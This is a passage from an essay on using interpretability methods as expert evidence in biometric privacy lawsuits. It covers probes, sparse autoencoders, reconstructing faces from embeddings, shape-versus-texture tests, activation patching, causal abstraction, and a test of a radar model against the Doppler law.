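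Using a simpler probe also helps. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Voita and Titov to score a probe's accuracy and complexity together, so that a quantity counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. The proposal includes no threshold for how simple a probe should be, and a probe that is too simple will miss some of what the network encodes.

None of this helps when the quantity is correlated with something else. Suppose the layer in the table held only x2, and the expert's test inputs included only the first and last rows. In both rows x1 equals x2 + 1, so a probe would again predict x1 perfectly, even though the layer does not contain it. Faces have many correlations like this. Men have wider noses than women on average, so a probe can predict nose width to some extent from an embedding that contains only sex.

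Testing a probe on a different dataset can reveal that it relies on such correlations. Rubab and colleagues used a linear map, in effect a large linear probe, to translate face embeddings into those of CLIP, a general model that gives comparable embeddings to pictures and captions. They could then search the faces for "an old person" and score the ranking, with 1 meaning that every matching face came before every other. For ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, the map scored 0.73 on UTKFace when fitted to other UTKFace photographs, but only 0.37 when fitted to photographs of celebrities, not far above the 0.28 of a random map. Much of what the map had learned from the celebrities evidently did not apply to other people. The drop was smaller for KPRPE, a different face network, from 0.76 to 0.61.

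An expert can also look for correlations directly by testing the nose-width probe on men and women separately. If its R² falls sharply, the probe was mostly detecting sex. This test works only for correlates that somebody has thought of, though in litigation the other side has an incentive to think of more. Each split also leaves fewer photographs to test on.

Probes also succeed on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment with BERT, an older language model. Researchers used linear probes on the activations at each layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained network's results were not significantly better than those of the random copies at any layer. In the same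 test for parts of speech, the trained network did significantly better only at the middle layers.

This happens because random layers scramble their input without destroying it. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model as it processed their names. The R² was about 0.45 before the first layer, because the numbers that represent each word contain some geographic information. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38. Trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network, but much of what a probe would find there was present before the first layer.

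The remedy is a significance test against random networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test checks whether training added anything, but a quantity can be present without training. If the legal question is whether a face signature contains geometry, showing that an untrained network's output would contain it too is no defence. The test is more relevant if "scan" means that the software must examine a face to extract something from it, since an untrained network doesn't extract anything in particular.

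Raw pixels are another useful baseline, particularly under a law that excludes photographs. *Challenging the Classical View* attached a linear readout to a network trained to recognise people and tested it on faces seen from a new angle. The readout named the right person 54% of the time, compared with 6% when applied directly to pixels and about 1% for guessing. A good enough observer could have worked out the identities from the photographs, but the network had put them in a form that a weighted sum could use.

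A network can also contain information it doesn't use, like x1 in the table, as Ravichander and colleagues pointed out in 2021. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from language models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations, known as latent thoughts, instead of in words. Earlier researchers had decoded the latent thoughts of one such model, Coconut, while it looked for a path through a network of linked facts. They found what looked like a systematic search, in which several candidate paths gave way to the correct one. Aswal and colleagues reproduced this pattern, but when they removed the thoughts, Coconut's accuracy only fell from 98.0% to 97.8%.

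On arithmetic problems, however, removing the latent thoughts cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Latent thoughts can matter little in one task and be essential in another, so evidence that a network uses them has to come from the task at issue in the lawsuit. Intervening on the activations can provide this evidence, though a network that has another way to compute the answer may still get it right after losing information it normally uses.

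Information that a probe can read but the network doesn't use is less of a concern in a finished face embedding than in a middle layer. Later layers can ignore part of a middle layer, but face recognition software usually compares two embeddings with a score computed from every number in both. Anything that noticeably shifts an embedding will therefore shift the score too, although perhaps not by enough to change which faces match.

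The last kind of false positive comes from running many tests without correcting for their number. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. They tested many spots in the brain without this correction and found some whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar experiment on a BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews to look for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer. Without a correction, some of the correlations were significant at the usual 5% level.

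An expert who checked each of the 512 numbers in an embedding against 20 facial measurements would run 10,240 tests, and about 500 would pass at the 5% level by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.000005. But the expert may also have tried six layers, four kinds of probe and three datasets before choosing the combination in the report, and the correction works only if it counts those tests too. The other party can ask for records of every test, or ask the expert to repeat the chosen test on new photographs.

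### False negatives

Most of these remedies make it harder for a probe to succeed, which raises the risk of missing a property that the network does encode. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a poor score that a network does not encode a property, because the probe may have been too weak.

Suppose one activation holds the angle of a person's head: −30 degrees for a turn to the left, 0 for straight ahead and +30 for a turn to the right. An expert wants to know if the network encodes whether the person is facing the camera. A linear probe's prediction can only rise or fall steadily as the angle increases, so it cannot separate 0 from both −30 and +30. If left and right turns are equally common, the probe's R² is 0. A linear probe on the square of the activation would work, because the square is 0 for people facing the camera and 900 for people turned either way.

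An expert can also test for the wrong version of a quantity. Face networks usually receive aligned photographs. If the alignment puts everyone's eyes at the same two points, the distance between the eyes in pixels is the same for everyone, so the network has no variation to encode. The ratio of eye distance to face width still varies, because aligned faces differ in width. An expert who tested only the pixel distance could truthfully report that it was not in the embedding, and still give a jury the wrong impression.

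*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used a linear probe to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. With ArcFace embeddings of celebrities, the probe accepted about 94% of true matches at a setting meant to let through about one false match in 10,000. The embeddings therefore contain identity information, as ArcFace is designed to ensure. But when Rubab and colleagues translated ArcFace embeddings into CLIP's space and compared them with a list of 500 celebrity names, the right name came first only 17% of the time. The figure was 63% for a face network built as a transformer, a more recent design that CLIP also uses. ArcFace's low score reflects how much identity information survived the translation more than how much the embeddings contained.

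The two papers also give very different impressions of CLIP. George and colleagues found that, with false matches kept to one in 10,000, the probe accepted only 16% to 20% of true matches from CLIP embeddings of the celebrities. They concluded that such general image models reveal little about identity. In the other paper, CLIP picked the right name out of 500 for 89% of photographs. The results may both be correct, because the first test was much stricter than picking the best of 500 names, and CLIP had probably seen many captioned photographs of these celebrities in training. But if a company denied that its image search could identify people, it would cite the first result and a plaintiff would cite the second.

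### What face embeddings contain

Researchers have known for years that face networks retain more than identity. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, studied two networks trained only to recognise people. They found that the final layer held information about age most strongly, then sex, then the sideways turn of the head, and that all three weakened during training. *Beyond Identity* (2020) reviews other early work that had recovered image quality, lighting, race and the personality traits people read into faces. *Deep Face Decoder*, by Križaj, Plesh and colleagues, summarises another early finding, that the directions in which embeddings vary most tend to match attributes people can recognise, such as sex and viewpoint.

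Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed this for newer networks and added detail. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, found that hair colour and even the photograph's contrast influence how embeddings are arranged, although the training labels contained only identities. The networks were less sensitive to some attributes than to others. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that linear probes could recover sex and camera angle from networks that recognise people by their bodies. The networks that were better at identifying people seemed to retain more of this information. The 2019 result might suggest the reverse, but it compared stages in the training of one network, whereas this study compares finished networks.

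The text searches by Rubab and colleagues show how accessible this information now is. With maps fitted to the same dataset, searches of face embeddings by age, sex and ethnicity scored between 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 for searches of the general models' own embeddings of the same photographs. The face networks had learned nothing about language, and the maps were fitted without labels for any of these attributes.

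The question in the BIPA cases is about face geometry, not sex, age or ethnicity. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues come closer to it in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They blended one part of the face, such as the nose, from many different people into the same photograph, so the images differed only in that part. They computed the embedding of each image, subtracted the average embedding for that photograph, and looked for the main directions in which the embeddings still differed. These directions therefore had to come from the part that had changed. They then used a decoder to turn embeddings back into pictures and found that moving along some of these directions changed one part of the face.

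This is good evidence that the embeddings contain information about particular parts of a face, and against the idea that they are too abstract to relate to noses or eyes at all. It is weaker evidence that they contain measurements of those parts, because copying in a nose from another face changes skin tone and shadows as well as shape, and the embedding might respond to the skin tone or shadows. A more direct test would train a linear probe to predict the measured width of the nose, test it on people who were not in its training data, and compare the result with the pixel and untrained baselines.

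The labels used to train emotion probes may not measure emotion. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that a network trained only to identify people also developed representations of facial expression. But in a set of posed photographs, the label "happy" means that someone was asked to smile. A probe that predicts this label therefore detects smiles, and the European Commission does not regard detecting a smile as emotion recognition by itself. Similarly, if actors raise their voices to sound angry, a probe for anger in speech may be measuring volume. To find out whether a speech recogniser encodes the speaker's identity, an expert would have to test the probe on both new sentences and new recording equipment. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising each person's microphone.

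### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the quantities someone chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder does not need them specified in advance. It is a second network that converts an embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one face, and learns to reconstruct the original embedding from that list. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, will correspond to something a person can recognise.

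In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues applied this to two face recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Their autoencoders turned each embedding of 512 numbers into 65,536 features, of which a few hundred were typically active at once. They sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, leaving out any that responded to only one person. Two examiners looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, and counted the feature as interpretable if they agreed on what the photographs had in common. Their labels included infants, baseball caps, bald white men, young Asian men and large foreheads.

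The researchers then asked 89 people to describe, in their own words, what each set of photographs had in common. About 98% gave an answer that matched "infants" or "bald white men". The figure was 60% for "overweight", 25% for "squinting", and 17% for "large forehead". So people were least likely to recognise the feature that sounds most like face geometry. This may partly be because people don't usually think to say "large forehead" when asked what a set of faces has in common. But an expert who relied on the label in court should expect to be asked about the 83% of people whose answers didn't match it.

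Correlation is a problem here too, because a feature that responds to a few individuals can look like a feature for whatever those individuals share. The 256 photographs behind the feature "older men, beards" showed only 65 different people, and 77 of the photographs showed the same man. Rot and colleagues tested the labels by editing photographs. When they removed the beards from 16 pictures, the average activation fell from 1.67 to 0, which strongly supports the label. When they removed the bindi, a dot on the forehead, from 62 pictures, the activation of the "bindi" feature fell from 1.73 to 0.39, so something else in those faces, or some trace of the editing, was still activating it.

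Showing only the clear features can also mislead. The examiners could make out no pattern in most of the features that responded to more than a tenth of all photographs, so the clear ones are weak evidence about the rest of the embedding. Clear features can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights. Anyone who wants to rely on such features in court should first run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the face network.

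### Rebuilding faces from embeddings

Gary McCoy, Meta's product manager, denied in *Zellmer* that someone could turn an embedding back into a face that resembles the original. Researchers have tested whether this can be done with other networks.

George and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Persona, tried four published methods for reconstructing a face photograph from its embedding. They counted a reconstruction as a success if a face recognition network matched it to the person in the original photograph. The success rate for ArcFace embeddings was between 67% and 100%, depending on the method. For CLIP and three other general image models, it was at or near zero with one method and at most a few percent with the others.

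The threshold for success was low. The judging networks gave each pair of images a similarity score between −1 and 1, and a reconstruction passed at about 0.11. In the photographs that Rubab and colleagues used, pictures of the same person scored about 0.5 on average and pictures of different people about 0.08. The scores varied enough that many pairs of different people would have passed at 0.11. But if the threshold had been that lenient for George and colleagues, reconstructions from the general image models would often have passed, and they almost never did. The ArcFace figures may still be slightly inflated, because one of the two judging networks was itself an ArcFace network.

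Methods that need fewer resources recover less. Rubab and colleagues passed their translated embeddings to two ordinary image generators that were not built for faces. The pictures agreed with the originals on 76% to 83% of seven simple attributes, such as sex, glasses and baldness, against roughly 60% for unrelated faces. But their similarity scores for identity were between 0.04 and 0.16, about what two strangers would get, so they did not show recognisably the same person. Most of the loss occurred in the generators, which did little better when given the embeddings they were designed for.

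These results show that "cannot be reverse-engineered" is not true of face embeddings in general, but they do not show that McCoy was wrong about Facebook's signatures. Facebook's system was older, and its training or the length of its signatures may have made reconstruction easier or harder. Success rates range from nearly zero to 100% across networks and methods, so a court can learn whether a particular network's embeddings can be reverse-engineered only if someone makes a serious attempt.

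Success also depends on who makes the attempt. Some of these methods need full access to the network, and even the simple linear map needs a few thousand photographs with their embeddings, which normally requires running the network. An outsider who found a stray signature from a secret system would be unable to use these methods, but the company that owned the system could use them, at least until it deleted the signature.

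McCoy also claimed that nobody could use a signature to identify a non-user. Someone could get around the lack of a stored template by reconstructing the face and giving it to a different recognition system that had a labelled photograph of the person. Matching embeddings directly to names is less promising for someone like Zellmer. When Rubab and colleagues tried this on a standard set of photographs of public figures, they correctly named 95% of pictures of people with more than 50 photographs in the set, but only 12% of pictures of people with one. A private person would presumably be harder to name.

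Reconstructing a face from an embedding is better evidence that the embedding contains information about identity than about facial geometry. An image generator trained on faces will produce one with two eyes at a plausible distance, even if the embedding contains nothing about that distance. When Rubab and colleagues used a random map in place of the fitted one, they got much the same generic face every time. To show that an embedding contains geometry, an expert would have to measure the original photographs and the reconstructions, and find that people with wide-set eyes in the first also had wide-set eyes in the second.

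## Experiments that change the input

An expert who cannot see a network's activations may still be able to run it. The simplest way to test whether the network tracks a regulated quantity is to change that quantity in the input, keep everything else the same, and record what happens to the output. Paired tests for discrimination, in which two applicants differ only in race, use the same design.

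Take the toy network that should answer "yes" when the ratio of eye distance to face width is above 0.45. An expert could test it on four faces, measured in pixels:

| Eye distance | Face width | Ratio | Correct answer | Answer if the network ignores width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 120 | 0.40 | no | no |
| 60 | 120 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 60 | 150 | 0.40 | no | yes |
| 90 | 180 | 0.50 | yes | yes |

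Moving the eyes from 48 to 60 pixels apart should change the answer to "yes", and widening the face to 150 pixels should change it back. Enlarging the whole face by half should not change the answer. The last column shows the answers of a network that only checks whether the eyes are more than 54 pixels apart. It gets one face wrong, and it would have passed if every test face had been 120 pixels wide.

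*From Images to 3D Shape Attributes* (2016) describes a successful test of this kind. The network estimated properties of an object's 3D shape, such as flatness, from one picture. The researchers varied the shape under six textures, including wood and leopard print. The rank correlation between the network's estimates and the true shape averaged 0.96, where 1 means a perfect match in order. A marble-like texture still shifted the flatness estimates, presumably because most marble statues are not flat.

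Face recognition software is harder to test this way because its output is not a measurement that an expert can compare with the truth. The experiment can show that an embedding depends on the shape of a face, and roughly how much, but not that it rises and falls with any particular distance on the face.

### Swapping shape and texture between faces

In *Shape vs. Texture*, Plesko, Goldmann and colleagues (2026) tested four current face recognition models on synthetic faces. They controlled each face's 3D shape and texture (surface colouring) separately, which let them combine one person's shape with another's texture. The models tended to rely more on texture. When the researchers covered parts of the image, they found that recognition by texture relied more on the region around the eyes, while recognition by shape drew more evenly on the whole face.

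Ferrari, Serpentoni and colleagues (2022), in *What makes you, you?*, also found that the eyes matter for face recognition. They pasted parts of one person's face onto another's. Their network recognised 96% of the original photographs, about 92% after they replaced the nose or the mouth, and 33% after they replaced the eyes and eyebrows. Swapping eyes between photographs of the same person lowered accuracy by only about two points, so clumsy editing does not explain the result. The experiment cannot separate the effect of eye shape from that of colouring, because pasting in another person's eyes changes both.

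Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, illustrate how strong a preference for texture can be. They trained a small network to recognise 2,000 computer-generated people, then made 10,000 versions of each of two faces with random changes to the shape, and 10,000 with random changes to the texture. The network named the right person every time when the shape varied, but its accuracy fell by about 55% when the texture varied. Even when much larger shape changes made the faces grotesque, it gave the original names 97% and 94% of the time. However, the network had to name one of its 2,000 people, and a product that can answer "nobody" might have rejected some of these faces.

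Even so, shape can matter a good deal. In *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022) varied only the shape of synthetic faces by wrapping each face's texture around three different 3D models. They did this for three sets of 1,000 faces and rendered the results at four angles from frontal to full profile. A recognition network matched images of the same texture less reliably when the shapes differed. The effect grew as the face turned sideways and more of its shape became visible.

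The effect was also larger for Asian faces than for white ones. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because their dataset had more white 3D models to choose from, so the three that best fitted a white face were probably more alike. If so, the difference reflects larger changes to the Asian faces and is weak evidence about the network.

Any comparison of shape with texture has the same problem, because the two have no common unit. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, found the opposite preference to Plesko and colleagues. They compared a target face with two alternatives that differed from it in shape or texture to various degrees. In front views, the network's activations favored shape in 60.4% of trials, compared with 70.1% for human observers. The two studies used different networks, but they also used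 different faces, and a large change to the jaw will tend to outweigh a faint change in complexion in any network.

### What a preference for texture means

The idea of setting shape against texture comes from research on object recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues made images such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Convolutional networks (CNNs), a common type of image network, more often answered "elephant", and people more often answered "cat". Researchers summarise such results with a score:

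shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave the shape's label for 11.7% of these images and the texture's label for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. This score leaves out the remaining 40% of images, for which the network gave neither label. It also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

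A network may use a cue even if another cue always overrides it when the two conflict. Suppose a face recogniser gives 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. Texture wins every conflict, so the measured shape bias is zero. But shape supplies 2 of the 5 points for a genuine match, and it decides between two people whose skin is equally similar. Xu and colleagues found something like this in their network. Changes in the shape of the jaw, mouth and forehead affected its score for one of the two people, and changes in the cheeks affected its score for the other, although it hardly ever changed which person it named.

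*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preference, which is the cue a network follows when cues conflict, from reliance, which is how much ordinary recognition depends on a cue. Researchers measure reliance by removing a cue and seeing how much accuracy the network loses.

This can reverse the conclusion. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed away the texture in ordinary photographs, and ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut the photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. It kept 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

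Jiang and colleagues reversed it again. They objected that one manipulation may simply destroy more of what distinguishes the categories than another does. Using a fixed set of simple image features, they estimated the damage as

damage = 1 − (separation after the change / separation before it)

where separation is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They then compared blurring, which removes texture, with bending the image, which distorts shape. At equal damage, all five of the CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

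An expert who testifies that a face network relies mostly on texture should expect similar objections. It helps plaintiffs that coverage under BIPA does not depend on which cue matters most. The Act has no exemption for scans of face geometry by software that also examines the skin.

Shape can also remain in the activations when texture determines the answer. Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from a CNN's later layers than its answers reflected. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found most of the shape information in the last few layers. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) used linear models in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* to predict the 3D positions of points on a face from five networks' embeddings. The predictions were less accurate for networks trained to tell people apart than for those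 trained to reconstruct images. But a simple summary of the raw pixels did about as well as the best networks, so the result shows only that the networks preserved geometry already in the picture.

### The limits of input tests

An expert often cannot change one quantity without changing another. If the eyes move apart while the face stays the same width, each eye also moves closer to the edge of the face, and the network may be responding to the distance between the eye and the edge. The expert can reduce this ambiguity by changing the ratio in several ways, as in the table.

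Shape and texture are particularly hard to separate. In these experiments, texture includes the colour of the eyebrows and the edges of the lips, so a new texture can also change where the eyebrows seem to be. Blauch and Behrmann (2019) note more generally that supposedly shape-free pictures of faces are not free of shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that changing the 3D shape also alters shading and shadows, which convey shape too. If a longer nose lowers a matching score, the network may be responding to the position of the tip or to the darker pixels beneath it.

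Removing texture altogether avoids some of these problems but produces faces unlike any photograph. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that networks tuned on face photographs failed almost completely when they had to recognise faces from geometry alone. Networks tuned only on textureless faces performed well on textured ones. The networks tuned on photographs may use geometry only in combination with texture, or the textureless faces may have been too unfamiliar for them to apply what they had learned, so their failure does not show that they ignore geometry.

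A network can also match a formula on every tested input and differ from it on others. Xu and colleagues' network was over 99.9% accurate on 10.5 million test images, and it became clear how little its answers depended on shape only when it was tested on the distorted faces. Daube and colleagues found that a summary of raw pixels predicted people's judgements of facial similarity almost as well as the best network did, until they turned the faces by 30 degrees. More testing helps, but trying every combination of ten measurements at ten values each would take ten billion images. A careful expert would therefore claim only that a network tracks a quantity over a stated range of poses, lighting and face shapes.

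Finally, an output may stay the same when a quantity changes because the software has measured that quantity and corrected for it. If alignment rescales every photograph until the eyes are 60 pixels apart, enlarging the photograph does not change the output, even though the software had to measure the distance between the eyes to rescale the photograph.

### What such tests would have added to *In re Facebook*

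Input tests would have contributed little under Facebook's narrow reading that a scan is an express measurement of facial features. The toy network whose middle layers carry only d − 0.45w would pass the test in the table without computing the ratio. Failing such a test would not have cleared Facebook either, because DeepFace's alignment step located the eyes and then moved them to standard positions. To avoid confusing the two, an expert would have had to test the network separately from the alignment step and report both results.

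These experiments are much better suited to Judge Donato's broader reading, under which geometry can mean the relative arrangement of parts. An expert could have rendered the same face with its eyes, nose and mouth in slightly different positions, kept the skin and lighting the same, and measured how much the face signature changed. Signatures also differ between ordinary photographs of one person, so those differences provide a baseline. If realistic changes in arrangement changed the signature more than a new photograph of the same person did, a jury could reasonably have concluded that the signature depended on the arrangement. Turk, Facebook's expert, could still have said that the software never explicitly detects a nose, but the broader reading doesn't require it to.

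Facebook would no doubt have cited evidence that face networks favour texture. This would have been awkward for Hashmi, the plaintiffs' expert, who had emphasised landmarks, but it would have been a weak defence. Much of what researchers call texture, such as the position of the eyebrows, is arrangement in the everyday sense that Donato adopted. Results from other companies' networks, or from synthetic faces, are also only indirect evidence about Facebook's.

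The plaintiffs could have run a crude version of the experiment without Facebook's help by uploading altered photographs of a willing friend and noting when Tag Suggestions stopped offering the friend's name. Losing the suggestion would have been useful evidence, but keeping it would have shown little, because changes in shape can alter a network's score without changing the name it gives. The plaintiffs would have needed Facebook's software or records to see the score.

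## Interventions inside the network

Changing a face in a photograph can show that a network's output depends on the arrangement of the face, but not how the arrangement affects the output. To find that out, an expert has to change the network's activations while it runs. This requires a copy of the network that the expert can run and alter, and in a lawsuit the other side usually controls the network.

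### Ablation, erasure and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which resembles neuroscience studies of which abilities an animal loses after damage to part of its brain.

1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Choose a component, such as a unit or a layer.
3. Run the network on the same inputs, but overwrite the component's activations with zeros, with their average over many inputs, with random noise, or with activations from an unrelated input.
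4. Compare the two sets of outputs.

In an ablation, the choice of replacement value matters. If a unit holds the width of a face and normally varies between 100 and 200, setting it to zero represents a face with no width, which may disrupt the rest of the network. Using the average, 150, is less disruptive. Even a well-chosen ablation gives limited information. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies are designed to test whether a network uses a concept, not how.

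Concept erasure is meant to remove one quantity from a layer and leave everything else in place. A common method is to train a linear probe for the quantity, remove the combination of activations that the probe uses, and repeat with a new probe. If the probe uses the sum of two activations, h1 + h2, erasure could set that sum to the same value for every input and leave the difference h1 − h2 unchanged.

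Activation patching replaces activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activations.
3. See whether the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

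Patching is usually better evidence than ablation because the experimenter predicts a particular new output. Almost any damage could stop a model from answering "Rome", but few kinds would make it answer "Paris".

### Necessity and sufficiency

An expert can patch a component alone to test whether it is sufficient to change the output, or patch everything except that component to test whether it is necessary for the change.

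Suppose a network holds the ratio of eye distance to face width in two separate units and outputs "yes" if either is above 0.45. The expert takes a face with a ratio of 0.40 and patches in activations from a face with a ratio of 0.50. Patching the first unit alone changes the output to "yes", so that unit is sufficient. Patching everything except the first unit also changes the output to "yes", because the second unit now holds 0.50, so the first unit is not necessary.

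The results reverse if the expert starts with the 0.50 face and patches in the 0.40 one. The answer stays "yes" whether the expert changes only the first unit or everything except it, so changing the first unit is necessary but not sufficient to change the answer. An expert who reports only one test in one direction can therefore make the same unit look essential or irrelevant.

### Causal abstraction

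To show that a network implements a procedure, an expert has to test each step of the procedure. Causal abstraction gives a precise definition of "implements". The expert writes the procedure as an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if setting any of these parts to new values always has the same result as setting the matching variables to the corresponding values.

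The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The expert runs the network on one input, called the base, and replaces the activations of one part with those the same part produces on a second input, called the source. The expert then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm to get a predicted output and checks whether the network's output matches it.

For example, a lender might say that its network adds the monthly incomes of two joint applicants, a and b, and approves the loan if the sum is above a threshold t that depends on the loan's size. All amounts are in thousands of dollars and below 10. Suppose the network has three middle units, h1 = 2a + b, h2 = b and h3 = t, and approves the loan if h1 + h2 − 2h3 is above zero. Units h1 and h2 together hold the sum of the incomes, because they add up to 2(a + b), but no single unit holds it.

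| Run | a | b | t | Sum used | h1 | h2 | h3 | h1 + h2 − 2h3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 6 | −2 | refuse |
| Source | 1 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | −4 | refuse |
| Base with the source's sum | – | – | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 | approve |

The network refuses both applications. The algorithm predicts that the base application would succeed with the source's sum, since 7 is above 6. The network does approve it when h1 and h2 both take their values from the source. Swapping only h1 gives 8 + 3 − 12 = −1, which is a refusal, so the expert would be wrong to say that h1 holds the sum.

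A second network has two middle units, h1 = a − t + 10 and h2 = b, and approves the loan if they add up to more than 10. It makes exactly the same decisions as the first network, but it subtracts the threshold before it adds the second income, so no part of it holds the sum of the incomes. One swap may not reveal this. If h2 takes its value from the source in the table, the total is 6 + 6 = 12 and the network approves the loan, as predicted. A different source has incomes of 6 and 1 and a threshold of 9. The incomes again add up to 7, so the algorithm again predicts approval, but swapping h2 now gives 6 + 1 = 7, a refusal. Swapping h1, or both units, also gives a refusal.

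Experts therefore run many swaps and report the share that come out right:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that answers all four possible inputs correctly but has an interchange intervention accuracy of only 81.25%. Two variables and 16 ordered pairs of inputs make 32 swaps, of which six fail. Even this score is inflated, because eight of the swaps replace activations with identical ones from the same input and so cannot fail when the network already answers correctly. Without them, the score is 18 out of 24, or 75%. Similarly, if an algorithm predicts that most swaps will leave the answer unchanged, a part of the network that does nothing will score well. An expert should therefore report separately on the swaps that ought to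 change the answer.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable would mean that all possible interventions of this kind have the same effect on the algorithm and the network. Nobody can check them all for a network that takes photographs. One example in Geiger and colleagues' paper has only 81 possible inputs but allows 531,441 combinations of a base input with two source inputs. The field has no accepted pass mark for a partial score, and Barez and colleagues describe its standards as still evolving. Even a perfect score would not rule out another algorithm that fits equally well.

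A trained network often spreads a quantity over many units in unknown proportions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which trains a small model to find the combination of activations whose swaps best match the algorithm's predictions. This method can find structure that tests on single units miss, but because it searches for successful swaps, it may also find combinations that work for the wrong reason.

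### Testing for a named formula

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, came closest to testing whether a network computes a formula that someone has named in advance. Their formula was the Doppler law:

f = 2v/λ

Here v is the speed at which an object moves towards or away from a radar, λ is the radar's wavelength, and f is the resulting shift in the frequency of the reflected signal. If the radar's wavelength is 5 centimetres, a person walking towards it at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by 40 hertz.

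The tested network imitates a radar. It receives the positions of 53 reflective markers on a moving person and predicts how much signal the radar will pick up at each frequency. The training data listed neither speeds nor Doppler frequencies, so the network had to work out any it used from the marker positions.

To test it, the researchers took recordings of random walks that they had kept out of the training data. They multiplied the part of each movement towards or away from the radar by a factor α and left the sideways part alone. An α of 0.5 halves the speed, and an α of −1 reverses the direction. They then reduced each predicted spectrum to its average frequency, with stronger signals counting for more. Under the Doppler law, multiplying the speed by α should multiply the frequency by α too. Their consistency score has the same form as the R² used for probes:

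M = 1 − Σ(m_network − m_law)² / Σ(m_law − average of m_law)²

For each α, m_network is the factor by which the network's average frequency changes, estimated across all the recordings, and m_law is the factor the law predicts. The sums run over the tested values of α. The network scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

This is strong evidence that the network's output is proportional to speed. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because the score compares each output with the network's own original output, so any constant factor cancels out. A network that computed 3v/λ would score the same as one that computed 2v/λ. If an expert in a legal case used the same score to test a car against the following-distance formula in UN Regulation 157, a car that always kept half the required distance would pass.

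Chen and colleagues also tested whether the network follows the law throughout the range in which it should. The radar can measure speeds up to 2.6 metres per second, and the fastest whole-body movement in the training data was 2.24, so they set the range of α at ±2.6/2.24, or about ±1.16. The network followed the law closely within this range but departed from it at higher speeds, up to twice the original, perhaps because the radar could not have measured such speeds or because the training data did not include them. In a separate test, they removed all movement towards or away from the radar and varied only the sideways movement. The network hardly responded, as expected, since sideways movement should make almost no difference.

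To find the parts of the network responsible, they then divided it into 18 components, mostly attention heads, which combine information from different moments or markers. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the score, then removed any of the latest additions that were unnecessary. This produced a circuit of nine components.

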